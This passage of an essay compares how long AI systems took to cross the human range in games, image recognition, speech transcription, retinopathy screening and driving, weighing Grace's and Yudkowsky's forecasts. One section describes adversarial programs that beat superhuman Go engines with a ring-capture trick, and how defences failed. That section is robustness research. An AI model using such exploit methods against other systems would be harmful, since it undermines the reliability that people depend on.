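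He was most bothered by the theory's implication that if evolution raised humans so far above chimpanzees so quickly, intelligence must be easy to scale up once you have the basic design. A hydrogen bomb is similarly hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. Easy scaling didn't match the AI he saw in 2017, when each improvement to a chess engine or driving program took a lot of work. He allowed that it might match later AI, after some critical mass.

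### How much of the spread is practice

All of this treats a chess rating as a sign of how good a mind is. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) objects that the debate confuses competence with the ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has played for several hours a day since he was five, while its author has played almost no chess, so the gap in skill between them comes mostly from practice. To measure differences in learning ability, you would have to compare Carlsen with people who have practised as much as he has.

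A reader of Grace's work made the same objection using language models as an example. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of general text, and may then train it further on one subject, such as British history. The extra training raises its score on history questions a lot, perhaps by the equivalent of twenty years of AI progress. But that gap measures the extra training and is little evidence about the general model. The reader also suspected that people choose competitive games partly because practice improves play so much. If so, chess would exaggerate the range of human ability more than most tasks do.

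Evidence that people learn at similar rates is thin. *Two explanations* points out that people who speed up lectures or speed-read retain less. It also quotes the educator Sal Khan's observation that about 15% of people in western Europe could read four hundred years ago, and that a literate person of the time would have badly underestimated how many could learn to read. This is good evidence that teaching can raise the bottom of the range, but not that everyone learns equally fast. The post proposes testing whether people with the same background and motivation learn new tasks at about the same rate, and whether most people could learn whatever the best can if they really tried, but it reports no results for either test. It also concedes that some people can't learn calculus however hard they work, and uses Grace's broken parts to explain them.

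If the objection is right, the decades that chess programs took to cross the human range are a poor guide to how long a machine that learns in general would take. Suppose the best tax adviser in the country is better than a trainee mainly because she has worked through thirty years of returns. A program that learns as well as the trainee won't need thirty years to study those returns, so it could cross most of the human range soon after reaching the trainee's level.

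A program that learns less efficiently might not. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, took a hundred million games to become as good as the champion Lee Sedol, two thousand times the roughly 50,000 he had played. A Go program can generate more games by playing itself, but our tax program can't generate real clients with secrets.

### Doubling a computer and doubling a brain

*The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015) gives a reason why general AI might cross the range of human ability faster than chess programs did. It compares the 30 to 60 Elo points that chess programs gained from each doubling of their hardware with a very rough estimate that doubling the size of a human brain would be worth about 300.

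The estimate starts from brain size, which has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 10%. A brain twice the average size would be about seven standard deviations above average, since 1.1^7 is about 1.95. Brain size has a correlation of roughly a third with intelligence, so seven standard deviations in size should correspond to about two in intelligence. To get from intelligence to chess, Grace used a figure of 300 points from Levitt's book *Genius in Chess*, which she called unjustified but checked for plausibility. If the 2,000 points of human chess ratings cover about seven standard deviations, each is nearly 300 points. If intelligence accounts for half of that, two standard deviations of intelligence add about 300 points (2 × 0.5 × 300).

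A player with a 300-point lead has an expected score of 0.85 per game, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for a lead of 30 to 60 points. Climbing from a beginner's rating of 800 to a champion's 2,800 takes about seven doublings at the brain's rate of 300 points per doubling, and between 33 and 67 at the old programs' rate of 30 to 60.

Nearly every step in this estimate is weak. Yudkowsky also cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and intelligence, but he warns of "reams of probable confounders", such as childhood nutrition. If nutrition improves both, larger brains may not be the cause of higher intelligence. The estimate also extends a pattern from ordinary brains to one far larger than anyone has. The "half" is ambiguous too. If it means that intelligence explains half the variance in chess ratings, the multiplier is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71, and the answer is above 400.

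Chimpanzees provide a rough check on the estimate of 300 points per doubling. Our brains are about four times the size of theirs, which is two doublings, so a chimpanzee should be only 600 points worse than a person at chess and should score about three points in a hundred games against a beginner, but chimpanzees can't play at all. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between the species to better algorithms and little to size. The estimate, if it means anything, therefore applies to brains that already work the way ours do, and it may not apply to an AI built on other principles. Grace presented it as suggestive and left open whether human intelligence scales so well and how much hardware matters compared with software.

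### From the width of the range to a crossing time

Grace expected general AI to "take some time" to go from barely employable to at least the competence of an AI researcher. She argued that a combination of many narrow skills, each crossing the human range gradually and at a different time, shouldn't improve much faster than the individual skills do. She also saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one. Her precedents took decades, but AI Impacts adds that they become less informative if progress starts to come from a different source, such as AI that improves itself.

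In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that once an AI begins sustained self-improvement, it might take anywhere from seconds to years to become superintelligent. He expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to improve quickly, with slow, steady progress in only a narrow range of cases. His forecast depends more on feedback, where each improvement helps the AI make the next, than on the gap in ability between the village idiot and Einstein. The history of chess programs therefore doesn't test it directly, because people improved those programs by hand.

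In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded on social media that he had underestimated how wide the range of human ability is, though he put it at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is far longer than Alexander's single day and far shorter than the decades that Grace found for board games.

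## How game-playing programs crossed the human range

Games have the longest dated record of machines competing with people, so they are a good place to test Grace's decades against Yudkowsky's five years. In 2020 AI Impacts published histories of several games. For each game, a researcher looked for the year a program first played as well as a human beginner and the year one first matched or beat the best people, then calculated the time between them. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate project with guidance from the AI Impacts researcher Rick Korzekwa, used the same template for poker.

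| Game | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at about 800 Elo | 2006: an engine's rating passes the human record | About 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956: Arthur Samuel shows his program on television | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the world champion | About 38, and at least 33 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier: programs play better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
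| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat someone new to the game | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 |
| Poker (limit hold'em) | 1997: Loki plays better than average | 2015: Cepheus becomes practically unbeatable | 18 |

Grace wrote most of these histories herself, so they do not independently support her view, and many of their facts come from Wikipedia. The evidence for the starting dates is especially weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that Samuel's program had reached beginner's standard by 1956, partly from a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points when shareholders saw the program. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses by the Go programmer David Fotland, who warned that the early data are poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

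Some of the dates when programs are said to have passed the best humans are doubtful too. The checkers program Chinook won its 1994 title only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six draws. Those draws suggest that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley rather than superhuman.

Both the start and end dates for StarCraft programs crossing the human range are uncertain. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dated the start from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar then beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, but he seems to have finished only 13th in that year's main championship circuit, and they played StarCraft II, a sequel to the 1998 game. Korzekwa's table lists the finish as "superhuman", while his text more carefully calls it a high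 professional level. Ten months later, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019), a newer version could defeat all but 0.2% of human players. The comparison with people also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a hand can.

The poker figure is probably too long, because it runs until programs played almost perfectly. An earlier program, Polaris, introduced in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals. Counting only up to that win, programs took about a decade to go from above-average play to beating professionals at limit hold'em. The starting date is also uncertain, because a program called ORAC reportedly beat professional-level players in private tests in 1983, then mostly lost to champions in public a year later. Wins at harder forms of poker followed quickly once the methods existed.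 Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019.

### Chess at forty-two points a year

Chess has the best data because of its ratings, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting figure, 800 points in 1957, from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another unsourced graph shows a program above 1,000 in about 1950. The evidence for when programs passed the best humans is much stronger. In 2006 a chess program called Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which was based on games between programs and had been calibrated with games against people. The human record was then Garry Kasparov's 2851, and Magnus Carlsen has since raised it to 2882.

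Going from 800 to 2851 in 49 years is an average of 42 points a year. A player needs a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, so at that rate the last 350 points to the record should have taken a little over eight years. The top program on the Swedish list had 2460 points at the end of 1998, 2594 a year later and 2902 at the end of 2006, so the climb from grandmaster to record took seven or eight years, close to that estimate.

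Most people would date the crossing earlier, to May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ (Internet Chess Club, 2025). Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, but six games are far too few to establish it. If Kasparov had won just one of the games he lost, he would have won the match by the same score. AI Impacts itself uses both dates. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* treats 1997 as the year chess programs became superhuman, which would make the crossing time 40 years instead of 49.

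Between those two dates, a match between a champion and a leading program was a real contest. *Chess & Artificial Intelligence*, an unsigned history, records that Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior, and that Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in 2006 after overlooking a mate in one. It calls the Kramnik match the last major one of its kind. The best chess players and programs were therefore roughly equal for about nine years.

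The length of that period depended on better software as well as better computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that a modern engine running on an ordinary computer of 1997 would be rated about 3,000. The best home program on the Swedish list that year was rated 2,418. By this estimate, an ordinary computer of 1997 could have beaten Kasparov if it had run modern software.

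### Ratings after the human record

The ratings of the programs that led the Swedish list at the end of each year did not level off near 2851, as they should have if human ability were a natural stopping point.

| Year | Leading program | Rating | Points above Carlsen's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | −1,251 |
| 1998 | Fritz 5.0 | 2460 | −422 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 20 |
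| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 356 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | 359 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3502 | 620 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 691 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.26.3 | 3586 | 704 |

From 2006 to 2020 the top rating rose by 48 points a year, slightly faster than the average over the previous 49 years. Part of the rise came from faster test machines. The top rating rose by 303 points in 2008, when the association introduced a new computer and a new version of Rybka together. Judging by AI Impacts' figures, the new computer accounted for about 120 of those points. Without them, the average from 2006 to 2020 is 39 points a year.

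The top engine ratings flattened after 2020, at about 700 points above the best human. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), the top six entries are within nine points of one another, and each has a margin of error of at least 25 points. An engine first passed 3600 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), after only 297 games. The association stopped publishing at the end of 2023.

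Programmers have kept finding improvements since then. The volunteer developers of Stockfish, a free engine, reported gains of up to 46 points for version 18 in January 2026 and up to 44 more for version 19 in September. Stefan Pohl (2026) plays thousands of games between versions on identical hardware, so differences in their ratings come from the software. On his list of 5 December 2026, Stockfish 16, from June 2023, has 3811 points, Stockfish 19 has 3905 and the newest test build has 3919. Stockfish gained about 29 points a year from version 16 to version 19.

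That figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones. Pohl starts his games from openings chosen to avoid draws, because engines this strong draw often. Even so, 63% of the 39,000 games behind the list were draws, and Black won only 41 games. A rising score therefore partly measures how well an engine uses the advantage the opening gives White, or defends against it.

We also can't subtract Carlsen's 2882 from 3905. Pohl calls his units "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human ratings exist for engines this strong. Ratings also depend heavily on the choice of pool. Stockfish 18 has 3875 points on Pohl's list, but *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives it 4093 and 3829 on two lists for chess variants with shuffled starting positions. A comparison by thinking time is easier to picture. Several years ago, the Stockfish developers estimated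 that version 11 could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of his time. If he had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game.

### AlphaGo as a leap or the end of a climb

Programs took much longer to master Go than chess, but their success then seemed sudden. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. According to The Guardian's *No Go*, it was the first program to beat a professional-level player. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first.

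None of these matches proves by itself that AlphaGo was better than every person. If two players are equally good, a given one will win a five-game match 4–1 or better about 19% of the time. Grace therefore used another result to date the crossing. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the version that played Ke Jie. She reasoned that if the older version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should win more than half. It seems very likely that the older version could, since he had just lost a match to it.

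Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Yudkowsky thought the result counted against the idea that AI always improves along a smooth trend, since a new algorithmic insight had produced a sudden gain in ability. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, found the win less surprising given the longer history of computer Go. Earlier programs mostly came from small teams with modest hardware, whereas DeepMind used far more people, data and computing power. He thought the win may have come a few years ahead of the old trend, but that people should have expected some jump from so much extra effort.

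The blogger Sarah Constantin came to a similar conclusion in 2017. She found that chess ratings had risen roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially, and that AlphaGo's rating rose at most linearly with exponential increases in its hardware. AlphaGo is clearly above the trend if we plot strength against time, but not if we plot it against resources, so the two sides can disagree while accepting all the same facts.

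Calendar time matters more than expense when asking how long machines and people stay near-equals. For Go professionals in 2015, the coming jump was sudden however much it cost to produce. But Brundage's reading helps with prediction, because it suggests that sudden jumps are likely when a rich laboratory takes up a problem that small teams had worked on before.

### Where the clock starts

The size of a crossing time depends heavily on where in the human range we start counting.

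| Start | Chess: time to 2006 | Go: time to May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner's level | 49 years | Over 30 years |
| Grandmaster or professional level | About 8 years | 19 months |
| First match win against one of the very best | 9 years | 14 months |

Grace is right that crossing the whole range, from beginner to champion, took decades. But experts in a field would see a machine as a serious rival only near the end of that range, and crossing that last part took much less time. Yudkowsky's figure of five years is too short for the first row. In the other two rows, it is too short for chess and too long for Go.

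Even in chess, where programs took 49 years to cross the human range, they were nearly equal to any given player for no more than about ten years. If two players are near-equals when their ratings are within 100 points, so that the weaker one scores at least 36%, a program improving by 42 points a year stays near-equal to a given player for less than five years. A generous limit of 200 points, at which the weaker player scores 24%, gives nine and a half years. The crossing took half a century because the human range is wide, and programs were passing different people throughout. They reached the level of an average club player, about 1500, in the early 1980s and that of the champion around the turn of the century.

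So chess supports the matching view less than one might expect from the 49 years. If the tax program improved at a similar pace, it would be about as good as our adviser for five or ten years, though it would take decades to overtake the whole profession.

### Why games may mislead

Games have fixed rules and exact results, and a program can easily play more of them. The computer scientist Michael Littman argued in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (Scientific American, 2016) that machines "will likely replace us in any well-defined task", because a specialised machine can leave out everything the task doesn't need, while people are good at too many things to be the best at one. Tax returns have rules too, but an adviser learns whether her advice was good only if the tax authority audits the client, perhaps years later. Passing human ability in work like hers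 is probably harder than it was in games.

They may also make it look too slow, because only a few enthusiasts wrote chess programs in that period, while companies now spend billions on AI. Old chess programs gained 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware, and at that rate the 350 points from grandmaster to record would take between six and twelve doublings. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings, which would shorten the climb from eight years to somewhere between two and three and a half. This only illustrates how much the calendar figures depend on the pace of investment, since nobody knows whether other skills respond to computing power as chess did.

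Selection distorts the record as well. As one of Alexander's readers pointed out, people stage contests where both sides have a chance. Computers passed people at multiplication too quickly for a rivalry to develop, and leaving out such tasks makes the typical crossing look longer than it was. Tasks at which machines still lose are also missing, because their crossings have no end date, and leaving them out makes the typical crossing look shorter. A researcher in 2020 couldn't have found a crossing longer than about seventy years, because programmable computers hadn't existed for longer than that. We can't tell from the handful of games in the table which of these two biases is larger.

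Matches between humans and programs also cluster in time, because champions and sponsors lose interest once the result is obvious. In chess, the famous ones all come from the few years when the result was in doubt. People therefore remember the period when the two sides were nearly equal, while the long period afterwards has left little except lists of engines playing other engines.

### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

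In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), written during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky was struck that AlphaGo's games looked evenly matched to human experts until it won them. He later added a note conceding that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had undone part of his argument, and that it might take years to learn what truly superhuman Go looks like.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any professional in ordinary games. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

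Its main trick relies on the rule that a group of stones is captured when the opponent surrounds it completely. The adversary sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late, and loses a large number of stones at once. A competent human player would see the danger many moves earlier.

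People could copy the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. The same strategy worked against other leading Go programs, so the weakness wasn't limited to one program.

Defending against the attack has been difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defenses: adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the usual kind of neural network with a different design. Some of these stopped the old attack, but new adversaries trained against each defended program won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games, respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

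The Elo scale assumes that one number per player predicts every pairing, but no set of ratings can fit all of these results. A score of 97% implies a lead of about 600 points, so the adversary should be rated about 600 points above KataGo. KataGo should be rated well above any professional, and professionals are well above amateurs, yet amateurs beat the adversary. Grace's inference from the 89 wins out of 100 also relies on Elo's assumption, though nobody has suggested that the newer AlphaGo was winning by a trick.

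"Superhuman" in the histories therefore means better than the best people against opponents who play the game in the normal way. Defenders of the word can reply that the contest was lopsided, because the adversary trained for millions of games against an opponent that never changed. Nobody has been able to do that to a human champion, who might have blind spots too. But a champion who lost to the ring once would watch for it in the next game, while KataGo kept losing to it until somebody retrained the program, and often lost to it afterwards.

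## How machines crossed the human range in vision, speech and driving

Unlike a game of Go, a photograph has no rules that determine the right answer, so people have to supply it. Other people then have to take the same test to establish the human level. The best-documented case is ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers held a yearly contest in which programs learned from about 1.2 million pictures and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. A program could name five categories for each picture, and its *top-5 error* was the share of pictures for which none of the five matched the official label.

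### The person behind the 5% figure

The usual human score on this test is an error of 5.1%, and it comes from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, tested two expert annotators. The one who scored 5.1% had practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, nearly half the time because the right category never came to mind. (The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who learned a lot about dog breeds to compete against an early program, writes that people jokingly call him the "reference human" for ImageNet.)

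The best program of 2014 got 6.8% wrong on the same 1,500 pictures. In February 2015 a Microsoft program reached 4.94% on the full test, which *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) described as the first published result to surpass people. The human figure came from only 1,500 pictures, so chance could move it by about a point in either direction, and the program's lead of 0.16 points means little. The paper also warned that the result didn't show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Later winners beat the human figure more clearly, according to the results in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

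| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A program without deep learning | 28.2% | 71.8% | 282 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 83.6% | 164 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 93.3% | 67 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 96.4% | 36 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 97.8% | 23 |

The programs' error rate halved about every 1.9 years up to 2014 and continued at about that pace from 2014 to 2017, while they were passing the human figure. Accuracy rose by more than 21 points in the first four years and by less than five in the next three, which looks like a plateau just above human level, but the gains had to shrink because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Halving the error from 5% to 2.5% adds 2.5 points of accuracy, and halving it again adds only 1.25. The organisers retired the contest after 2017.

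AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that programs took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, from 1998 or earlier to 2012. They passed the trained annotator three years later and kept improving for at least five more years. The untrained level is the median of five people (the researchers and some friends), who got between 74% and 89% right with no time limit. Going from their median error of 19% to the trained annotator's 5.1% takes less than two halvings, so at the contest's pace it should have taken about three and a half years.

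*AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the same history differently. It counts a program as a beginner when it makes about twice as many mistakes as the trained annotator, and as superhuman when it makes half as many. By those definitions, programs reached beginner level in 2013, matched people in 2015 and became superhuman in 2017.

With a better human baseline, the crossing on ImageNet came about five years later than was reported. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) objected that allowing five guesses makes some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that sees a turtle can name all five. They allowed one guess, accepted any object that was in the picture, and trained five people (all co-authors) much more thoroughly, with a 400-page guide and help from a dog-show judge. The five scored between 91.9% and 97.3%.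 The best program of 2020 scored 95.5%, close enough to the best person that chance could explain the difference, but all five people beat the programs of early 2015.

Even then, results varied by the type of image. People made more of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs. On the 590 categories of objects, the best person got more than 99% right, while the best program got 95% right.

### When the answer key is wrong

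Suppose the tax office graded its program against the adviser's old returns. The program would lose a mark whenever it got something right that she had got wrong. However good it became, its score would stay below 100%, and the limit would depend on her mistakes rather than on how well people can do taxes.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers use to compare programs. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet category.

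Some programs now score as high as the wrong labels should allow. Among pictures that show at least one of the categories, 8.6% have a wrong original label, so someone who never named an absent object could match the original labels at most 91.4% of the time. The program EVA-02 matches them 91.3% of the time with a single guess, yet by the new labels it is also wrong on 8.6% of the pictures. The published figures imply that it repeats at least a third of the wrong original labels, presumably because the pictures it learned from contain similar errors. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had already found that some recent progress came from learning the quirks of the labelling process, and that human annotators on average preferred the programs' answers to the original labels.

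Making a picture test harder can increase its share of wrong labels, because designers often keep only the pictures that current programs get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 61% of the pictures that all 66 programs got wrong were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. Only 11% of the pictures they all got wrong were correctly labelled and showed a single kind of object. A collection of pictures that no program gets right is therefore weak evidence that people can recognize objects that programs can't.

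In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a leading program had made on a set of 20,000 pictures. They decided that 298 weren't clear mistakes, which raised the program's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. But about 40% of the remaining errors, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle, would be obvious to a person who knew the categories. The corrected score is slightly above the 97.3% of the best person in Shankar and colleagues' study, but the two were probably about level, because the reviewers rechecked only answers marked wrong, which could only raise the program's score.

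### Unfamiliar pictures

Programs learn from pictures that resemble the test, which may inflate their scores. To check this, researchers repeated ImageNet's original collection process to build a new test, ImageNetV2. When Shankar and colleagues gave both tests to five people, each person's two scores were within a point of each other. Every program they tested scored five to eight points lower on the new test, and the best one fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, more than doubling its error rate.

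*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) argues that an ideal program should show no large drop on such tests, because people checked the labels and do equally well on both sets. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) disputes how much the drop means. It tested 315 programs and found that the drop shrank noticeably when any valid label counted as correct. Accepting only one label can't explain the whole drop, because Shankar and colleagues also accepted any valid label and still found one.

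Bad labels may explain some of the rest. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 pictures are mislabeled, based on cases where two strong models agree with each other but not with the label. The estimate assumes the models are as reliable on the new pictures as on the old ones, which is the point in dispute.

Recent general-purpose models lose less accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar picture, toys and drawings of objects. On these, EfficientNetV2, an image program trained on ImageNet's labels, scores 9.8 points below its usual level, while GPT-5.4 falls by 2.3 points. But GPT-5.4 starts from a lower score and still gets fewer of the toys and drawings right, 75.6% compared with 79.0% for EfficientNetV2 and 87.3% for EVA-02. Without human scores on the same pictures, we can't tell how much of the gap between models and people has closed.

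### Transcribing a telephone call

Speech researchers calculate a transcript's *word error rate* by counting the words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and dividing by the number of words in a reference transcript. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), a Microsoft paper, measured the human rate by running recorded telephone calls through the company's usual transcription service, in which one person types and another corrects. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on calls between strangers and 11.3% on calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's program had error rates of 5.8% and 11%, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025).

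IBM researchers doubted the human figures and ran their own transcription effort. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concluded that programs hadn't yet reached parity on calls between strangers, and that parity on calls between friends and relatives was "a distant dream". Human error rates depend heavily on how carefully people transcribe. The Microsoft paper cites earlier measurements, on other recordings, of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. A program with a 5.8% error rate would do better than the quick transcribers but worse than the careful ones. People also made the reference transcripts, so there was no independent record of what the callers had said.

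In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), the programs Whisper and Parakeet recognised speech more accurately than human listeners in every condition tested, including noisy recordings and recordings that software had cleaned up. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that dictation systems had error rates of 0.8 to 2.5% on normal speech.

When people whispered, however, four of those systems left out between 26% and 32% of the words. One of them did so mainly because of a component that detects when somebody is talking, and a more relaxed setting cut the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), one program's error ranged from 3% to 32% across thirteen people talking spontaneously. These two studies don't show that people would have done better.

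*Challenges in Automated Processing of Speech from Child Wearables* (2025) compared people and software on audio from recorders worn by young children. The task was to identify the type of speaker, such as the child wearing the recorder or another child. A second human annotator scored 69.8 out of 100 on average against the first annotator's labels, while a system built on the smallest version of Whisper scored 40.6.

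### Twenty years just below the eye doctors

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, and doctors screen for it by examining photographs of the eye. A screener's *sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients the screener catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients the screener clears. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Aysja Johnson averaged the results of 14 ophthalmologists, each judged against the pooled opinion of several experts, and got a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%.

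The first program Johnson found, from 1996, had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 83.5%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, the average ophthalmologist would miss 18 cases and raise 45 false alarms, while the 1996 program would miss about 12 and raise about 149. In 2016 a Google program reached a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%, so it would miss two or three cases and raise about 59 false alarms. It performed about as well as the eight ophthalmologists in its study. None of the programs Johnson found from the years between had beaten the experts on both measures. She estimates that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but her own dates are twenty years apart.

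Here too, the result depends on which people we compare with the program. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes a later study in which ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 pictures. According to Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy*, unaided general ophthalmologists were significantly less accurate than the program, but retina specialists were about as accurate.

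Grading retinal images was harder in clinics than in collections of good photographs. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician reports that the first program to receive regulatory clearance, in 2018, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 patients. In Thailand, a program matched retina specialists in community screening but rejected 8% to 39% of the images as too poor to grade. Poor lighting and bad internet connections also disrupted the work.

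### Driving since 2017

In 2017, Scott Alexander had the impression that driving programs were stuck inside the human range. His essay suggested that they already had better reflexes than people and didn't get lost, but coped badly with ice or animals running into the street. We can now check that impression, because if the programs had been stuck, we would expect them to still be in that range.

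The best data come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) compared its cars with human drivers using data up to October 2023. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises a larger study from 2025, and Waymo now publishes running totals. These comparisons rely largely on the company's own research. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, published its own study in July 2026 and reports the results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

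| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Any injury | 85% fewer |
| eWeek | 56 million | Suspected serious injury | 85% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Any that a person would typically report | 68% fewer |
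| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |

Waymo takes its human figures from police crash records for passenger cars in the same cities, leaves out freeways and adjusts for which streets its taxis use most. It also adjusts for the 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The result for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

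IIHS used crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. Because these include trivial scrapes, its researchers judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported, leaving 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both could be right, but the size of the reduction depends on which crashes are counted.

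These studies all use a human average that includes drunk and sleepy drivers. They show that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the streets they use, but not that they are safer than the best one. Crashes are too rare for anyone to measure the best driver this way. At the human benchmark rate Waymo uses, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have one about every 27 years. At Waymo's own rate of 0.67, they would have one about every 150 years. Many people never have an injury crash, and we can't tell from their records which of them are that safe and which are lucky.

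The forecast that driving programs would not improve further was wrong for ordinary city driving, where they now do much better than the average person. The weakness Alexander named, driving on icy roads, is largely untested because roads in Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta are rarely icy.

It is also unclear whether the cars have kept improving relative to people. Their injury crash rate was 85% lower than human drivers' in the data to 2023 and 82% lower in the data to 2026, though the cities and the method of comparison changed in between. Some of the remaining crashes may be outside the cars' control, since Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and a well-driven car can still be hit from behind at a red light. Its rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96% lower than human drivers' at intersections, but only 48% lower for rear-end crashes.

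### Crossing times compared with games

| Task | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | 2012: better than untrained people | 2015: better than one trained annotator | 3 |
| ImageNet, stricter test | 2012, as above | 2020: about level with the best of five trained people | About 8 |
| Retinopathy | 1996: just below experts | 2016: level with experts | 20 |
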